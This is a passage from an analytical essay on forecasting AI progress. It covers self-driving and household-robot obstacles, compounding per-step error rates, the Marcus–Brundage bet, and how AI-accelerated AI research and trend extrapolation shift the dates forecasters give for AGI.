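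Brooks knows the subject well, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He also has a commercial interest, because he now runs a company that sells a different kind of robot from the humanoids he criticises. His forecasts are safe ones, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 counts as correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. His record is good evidence that the promises were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence of when useful home robots will arrive.

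### Why these obstacles lasted

A fleet of self-driving cars meets strange situations far more often than any one driver does. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 83 years. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, so they would have met it about 270 times. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists some of the situations the cars have failed to handle: work zones, flooded streets, school buses with their stop arms out, a power cut, and the traffic around a fireworks display.

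Fixing one such failure does not always prevent similar ones. Waymo took corrective action after its cars entered work zones in the spring, but they entered another in November. People generally understand what a closed road is after seeing just one.

Human helpers can cover for rare failures as long as the failures come one at a time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

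Data from the physical world is also slow to collect. Developers can use thousands of computers at once to attempt proofs. A robot that tried to fold a shirt once a minute, day and night, would need nearly two years to make a million attempts, and something would have to crumple the shirt again and judge each fold. A hundred robots could do it in a week, so spending more money helps, but Brooks doubts it will help enough. He thinks robot companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. A video of someone finding their keys in a bag by touch, for example, would contain almost none of what their fingers felt.

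Small error rates are a further reason, and they affect office work as much as driving. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Number of steps at which the chance is half |
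|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | About 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it turns a system that usually fails at the whole job into one that usually succeeds. Forecasts of when such obstacles will fall can therefore easily be too early or too late. A system can improve from 90% to 97% per step and still almost never finish the job, so observers see no progress for years, and then the obstacle may fall quite suddenly.

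The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and go uncorrected. An agent that is right 99% of the time but catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time. Coding agents can often fix their mistakes by running tests and trying again, but a self-driving car cannot undo having driven into a work zone.

The same arithmetic helps explain why famous mathematical problems were solved before housework was automated. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a proof checker reliably recognises a correct proof. With 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, though the true figure would be lower because real attempts by the same model are not fully independent. A system can therefore be extremely useful in mathematics even if it fails 99 times out of 100,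 while a driving system that fails at one junction in 100 is useless.

### Which predictions people retell

Overcoming a barrier makes news, but a barrier lasting another year does not, so lists of fallen barriers grow while hardly anyone keeps a list of those that remain. Self-driving cars are an exception because so many people publicly predicted when they would arrive and were later seen to be wrong.

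Lists compiled by sceptics are selective too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the forecast of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four misses included the forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Bold predictions get attention partly because they are unlikely, so a 20% success rate is less damning than it sounds. Neither kind of list shows how often barriers fall on time, even if every entry is accurate, because nobody knows how many predictions the compilers left out.

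Before November 2026, one could reasonably wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The best protection against this is to name the barrier in advance. That month, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had for decades named this very result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and his remark that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

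Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a similar test for household robotics, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. If Brooks is right that no robot yet exists that can get around almost any home, that barrier still stands. Together, the two tests suggest that AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in housework, so an observer who had chosen only one of them in advance would have misjudged AI's overall progress.

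### Tests, abilities and goalposts

People often name a test after the ability they hope it measures. Mitchell calls this "wishful mnemonics", a term from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers named a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. When models beat people on a set of questions about short passages, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Some models had found shortcuts, which were patterns in the wording that let them answer without following the passage.

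Waymo's safety figures raise a similar problem even if they are correct. The company calculates that its cars have been in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. California nonetheless called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Both can be true, because a car that rarely crashes may still handle a road closure badly. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures are also hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

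When AI passes a test, critics who say the test never measured general intelligence are accused of moving the goalposts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on September 6, 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticised both, objecting that Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten harder tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

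The critics answer that the first tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. They argued in *Nature* in early 2026, and at greater length in Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that it was the optimists who had changed the definition of AGI. The term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, but some people now use it for high scores on benchmarks or for economically useful work.

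The reply that a test was only ever a proxy is more convincing from someone who said so before AI passed the test. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, warns that solving its puzzles would not prove that a system is AGI. But according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it had also expected AI to go on needing more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, and Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels. Even when critics are right that a test was only a proxy, they should admit that they expected it to last longer.

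Definitions of success can also loosen over time. The taxi services that people now call self-driving would not have met the definition executives used in 2017, and Brooks relaxed that definition when he scored his prediction about 50 cities.

### Ten tasks fixed in advance

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with terms that neither could easily change later. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. On the money alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above about 91% (20,000 / 22,000).

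The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They ruled out using ten separate systems, each built for one task. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges will decide the bet, so the verdicts below are only unofficial judgements based on public results.

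| Task | State in December 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its characters and plot twist | Unclear | Models accept video, but often misread what they see. |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably feasible | A whole novel fits in a model's context. Reliability is the open question. |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything | Unclear | Models write well enough to be readable but still state falsehoods with confidence. |
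| Master the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Partly done | Astra learns small unfamiliar games efficiently. Commercial games are much larger. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear | Software can check that a case exists, but not so easily that it supports the argument. |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear | Agents finish jobs of a day or more. Showing that code has no bugs is hard. |
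| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown | No AI-written book has that standing. |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown | The same is true of screenplays. |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Arguable | AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but with disputed or substantial human input. |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible | AI has done this for very long and difficult proofs. |

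Marcus forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, and that looks right. On September 3, 2026, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution five days later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, so his count is probably out of date for at least the last task. The computer-checked version of the Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The bet, however, requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

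The discovery task will be harder to judge because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and because Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, though Mowshowitz thought the figure should have been over 95%. The staff see unreleased models, but they are hardly neutral.

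Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. If those are the two that require prize-winning writing, as they could be, he would need all the other eight, including those that demand reliability. Marcus is therefore more likely than not to win, although Brundage still has almost 13 months. A win for Marcus would not show that AI lacks generality, because most people could not do four of the tasks either, which the pair describe as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans.

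Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra, because he agreed to them about ten months before the definition he co-signed appeared and 20 months before Huang's announcement. Forrester's complaint is wrong on this point, but with two published standards, Marcus can still point to whichever one AI has not yet met.

### What a fair sample would look like

To measure how long predicted barriers usually last, researchers would have to choose the predictions before looking at the outcomes. They would collect every dated forecast about AI from some period, including forgotten ones, and draw a random sample. The sample would need to include both predictions that AI would do something and predictions that it wouldn't, and to cover robots as well as text and mathematics. Judges who did not know who had made each prediction would score it using the definitions of the time.

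The collections discussed so far all fall short of this. The 2016 survey comes closest, because the researchers fixed 32 milestones in advance and somebody else scored them, but it samples the questions its organisers thought of rather than the predictions people were making. Brooks and the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027 score their own predictions. The AI 2027 forecasters reviewed their first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), and a comment on the AI Futures blog says AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted. Planned Obsolescence used a good design on a small scale. Its author fixed ten forecasts in January 2026, giving five an 80% chance of coming true and five a 20% chance, so about five should come true if the forecaster is well calibrated. The author then scored them with a lot of help from AI models.

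*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet in which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would occur by January 1, 2026. The list included both mathematical and physical tasks. One person who worked with robots answered "no", for 2026 and for 2030, to both a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but nothing in Brooks's account suggests that a robot was close to doing the dishes.

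A fair sample should also record how far off each prediction was. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A different OpenAI model solved one a little over eight months after McLau's deadline. The researchers who expected such a problem to last until 2050 were wrong by far more, but a list of failed hype would leave them out because the date they predicted was too late.

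## From a list of obstacles to a forecast date

Two forecasters can agree on which obstacles remain and how long each will last but still give dates years apart, because the date also depends on how the obstacles relate to one another and whether the list is complete.

### Adding and multiplying

Ten obstacles that each take six months to overcome would take six months if researchers could work on them all at once, and five years if each had to wait for the one before. Most real lists probably include both kinds of obstacle. Developers can improve vision and reduce hallucinations at the same time, but they can't properly test whether an agent learns a job over six months until it is reliable enough to hold the job.

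Even with parallel work, six months is too short unless every obstacle takes exactly as long as expected, because the slowest one sets the date. Suppose six months is only the average, and an obstacle that is still standing is as likely to fall in one week as in any other. With ten standing, the first falls after 6/10 of a month on average. The next takes another 6/9 of a month, and so on until the last, which takes six months by itself:

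6 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 17.6 months

That is nearly three times Conjecture's limit, although the average obstacle meets it.

As a second illustration, suppose five obstacles each have an 80% chance of falling within two years. If they are independent, the chance that all five fall is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If either all fall or none do, it is 80%. The true figure is usually somewhere in between. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each obstacle has a 95% chance of falling if it goes well and a 65% chance if it goes badly. Each obstacle still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five fall is now (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2, or about 44%.

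Multiplying the probabilities of each obstacle falling gives absurd results for a long list. If each of Cremer's 40 limitations had an independent 80% chance of falling, the chance of all 40 falling would be about one in 7,500. Splitting one obstacle into two also lowers the result, although nothing about AI has changed. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by asking how likely each obstacle is to fall given that the earlier ones already have. Once models can process images well, for example, judging whether a video is physically plausible may look much easier.

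### Obstacles that appear later

In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected winning gold to be one more benchmark. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and in a second interview, *Grant Sanderson* (June 2026), Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right. Patel then asked whether AI might solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. AI solved one in September and still could not do many ordinary jobs.

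Someone who listed Olympiad mathematics as the only remaining obstacle in 2023 would have forecast AGI for 2025. The other obstacles already existed, but they were hard to see while models were failing at school mathematics. A forecaster can allow for such surprises without knowing what they will be. Suppose that whenever the last known obstacle falls, there is an even chance of finding another, and that each new one takes a year. The average delay is then one year, with a one in eight chance of three years or more. Capture-recapture is meant to estimate how many obstacles nobody has named, but the forecaster also needs to know how long they will last.

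Obstacles that experts haven't named can only make the forecast date later. Some of the named ones may not need to be solved, which would make the date earlier. Continual learning, for example, has turned out to be unnecessary for day-long coding jobs.

### Three forecasts and the steps behind them

Adam Khoja gave his forecast in the article he wrote with Laura Hiscott in October 2025, and Patel gave his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo is part of the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario.

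| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date | What remains, in the forecaster's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoja, October 2025 | A publicly released model that scores above 95% on the ten-ability definition of AGI | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | A breakthrough in continual learning, and ordinary work on visual reasoning, predicting the physical world, hallucinations and spatial memory |
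| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | AI that does AI research as well as the best people, and then everything it would help to solve, including learning on the job |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | More than better software: Erdil doubts that AI can improve itself very far on fixed computing power and data |

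The three men are forecasting different things, and the choice of target can affect the forecast date more than any obstacle. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the 2023 survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Khoja's target leaves out physical skills, while full automation presumably includes physical work such as plumbing.

Khoja's date depends mostly on continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott called the most uncertain of the gaps. If each of the four ordinary items had an independent 95% chance of being finished by the end of 2028, the chance of finishing all four would be about 81%. An overall chance of 50% would then require about a 61% chance of a breakthrough in continual learning. Khoja also seems to expect the odds to improve with time. If success were equally likely in every month, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would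 imply only about 68% by the end of 2030, not 80%. The article doesn't explain how Khoja arrived at the 50% or 80% estimate.

Patel changed his forecast the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and the main obstacle he saw, that models don't learn on the job, is still there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says current AI is worse than people at almost everything and still can't be his video editor. But he now expects AI, rather than people, to solve the problem. After watching AI's progress in mathematics, he thinks it will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. His forecast therefore depends almost entirely on one obstacle, matching those researchers, and he expects the others to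 fall quickly after that.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such a process will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" as research accelerates. Erdil is still optimistic about particular obstacles. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he thinks full automation is a long way beyond that, so he could agree with Patel about next year's obstacles without accepting Patel's date.

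### When AI does the research

AI that speeds up AI research would shorten every estimate on a list. In the earlier example, ten obstacles that take six months each and have to be solved in order take five years. If each success makes research 20% faster, they take about two and a half years. But if each obstacle also needs 20% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel and the total is five years again. Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about which effect will be larger.

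For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to discuss this possibility. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and had 14 core questions about how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks would follow.

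Seventeen of the 25 expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI would first get very good at programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole projects. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

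Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five, though some interviewees thought more investment would solve the computing problem. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy and that recognising the good ones would be the bottleneck. One PhD student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

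The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers have seen more of the technology, and one recalled earlier arguments about AI's limits that "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. A professor described the opposite pressure in universities, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. The sample wasn't random, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviewees' positions into categories. The interviews are good evidence of which obstacles these researchers had in mind, but they predate most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up research.

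Much of that evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly to AI assisting people, who were still in charge. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

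This is stronger evidence than the interviews, since METR saw internal data and talked to key staff. But outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also concerns well-specified tasks, and a company could double its speed on those while making little progress on the obstacles that are hardest to specify.

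### Limited computing power and slow experiments

Faster researchers do not mean equally fast research. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to show why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation. In the model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important for finding better methods:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

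If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research work. Progress also comes from companies using more computing power for training, so methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates that this takes between four and nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

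Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on average, staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is encouraging, but the staff figure comes partly from informal polls, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Under the formula, going much further would also be hard, because discovering methods ten times as fast would take 100 times as much research work if computing power for experiments stayed fixed.

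The limit is tighter if one kind of work can't replace another at all. Thomas Kwa of METR makes this argument about programming, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double its speed.

Waiting for results has the same effect. An obstacle that needs six months of thinking and six months of trials would still take 6.6 months if AI made the thinking ten times faster. This matters little for a new training method that researchers can test on a small model overnight, but a great deal for a household robot or an agent that is supposed to improve over six months in a job.

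Patel thinks AI research suits the abilities AI already has. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians prove theorems partly to understand something, but AI companies will use a training method that works even if nobody understands it. Patel therefore expects a persistent search through combinations of known ideas to be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the Transformer, which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

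A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone must first define a measure of success that a model can't cheat, and that this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered with several measures that do not depend on any particular kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

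This is a reasonable answer for pretraining, where the model's error on new text is an accurate measure that is easy to compute. It is less convincing for learning on the job, which Patel considers the most important obstacle, because mastering a game quickly is a poor measure of the learning that happens over six months of work with an editor. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had days to keep trying and still wrote papers that deserved rejection. Patel could be right that AI companies need less judgement from their researchers than a conference does, but nobody has shown that they can do without it.

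### Forecasts that extrapolate a trend

Some forecasters extrapolate from the rate of AI progress instead of starting from a list of obstacles. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees did this with METR's measure of task length, which was doubling about every four months. The interviewee estimated that reaching 40-hour tasks would take perhaps five more doublings, so "you can put it on a calendar". At that rate, five doublings take about 20 months, which puts the date in spring 2027.

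The AI Futures Project has used the same measure to forecast an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes two changes to Kokotajlo's assumptions. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and required AI to complete one-year rather than three-year tasks 80% of the time.

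A rough calculation shows how much such choices matter. Going from the April 2026 record of 1.5 hours to three working years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at 5.5 months each. The new assumptions lower the target to one working year, about 2,000 hours, and the doubling time to four months. Reaching that target takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months, so the date moves forward by two years. Kokotajlo's actual model is more complicated, and his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

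The required task length is the weakest part of this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they don't know how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but this has a similar problem, because they still have to decide how large a speed-up counts as automation.

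The group's forecasts changed sharply after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

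Moving a forecast by three years in a few months may be a proper response to important news, but the forecast can't have been very secure beforehand. The group's earlier record is mixed. AI had advanced more slowly than in the group's scenario, though a July 2026 update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* raised the measured pace from 65% to about 75% of the predicted one. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Both findings can be true, because how far AI has come is a separate question from how much it is helping with research.

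Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measured trend is misleading. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. According to Naam, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but the criticism is serious because the forecasts are about these research tasks. Writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If forecasters can't tell how capable AI currently is, the trend is of little use to them.

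Unlike a list of obstacles, extrapolation can allow for obstacles that nobody has foreseen. The past rate of progress already reflects time spent on such obstacles, so the trend accounts for new ones if they keep appearing at the same rate. A trend forecaster in 2023 didn't need to know that poor perception would hold models back on visual puzzles. The method fails if a future obstacle is much harder than past ones, or if the measure being extrapolated doesn't detect it. For example, the length of software tasks that models can complete could keep doubling for years while household robots made little progress.

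A list of obstacles shows more clearly than a single curve what would change the forecaster's mind. If a company released a model that learned new skills for months without forgetting old ones, Khoja should bring his date forward, and if nobody has done so by 2029, he should push it back. Someone who relies on a single curve has no reason to react to either event until the curve changes. But a list leaves out any obstacle its author failed to think of, and readers can't see those gaps in the final date.

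Forecasters could combine the methods by tracking a separate trend for each obstacle. For continual learning, testing newer models on the same tasks from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark would give the first real estimate of how fast that obstacle is falling.
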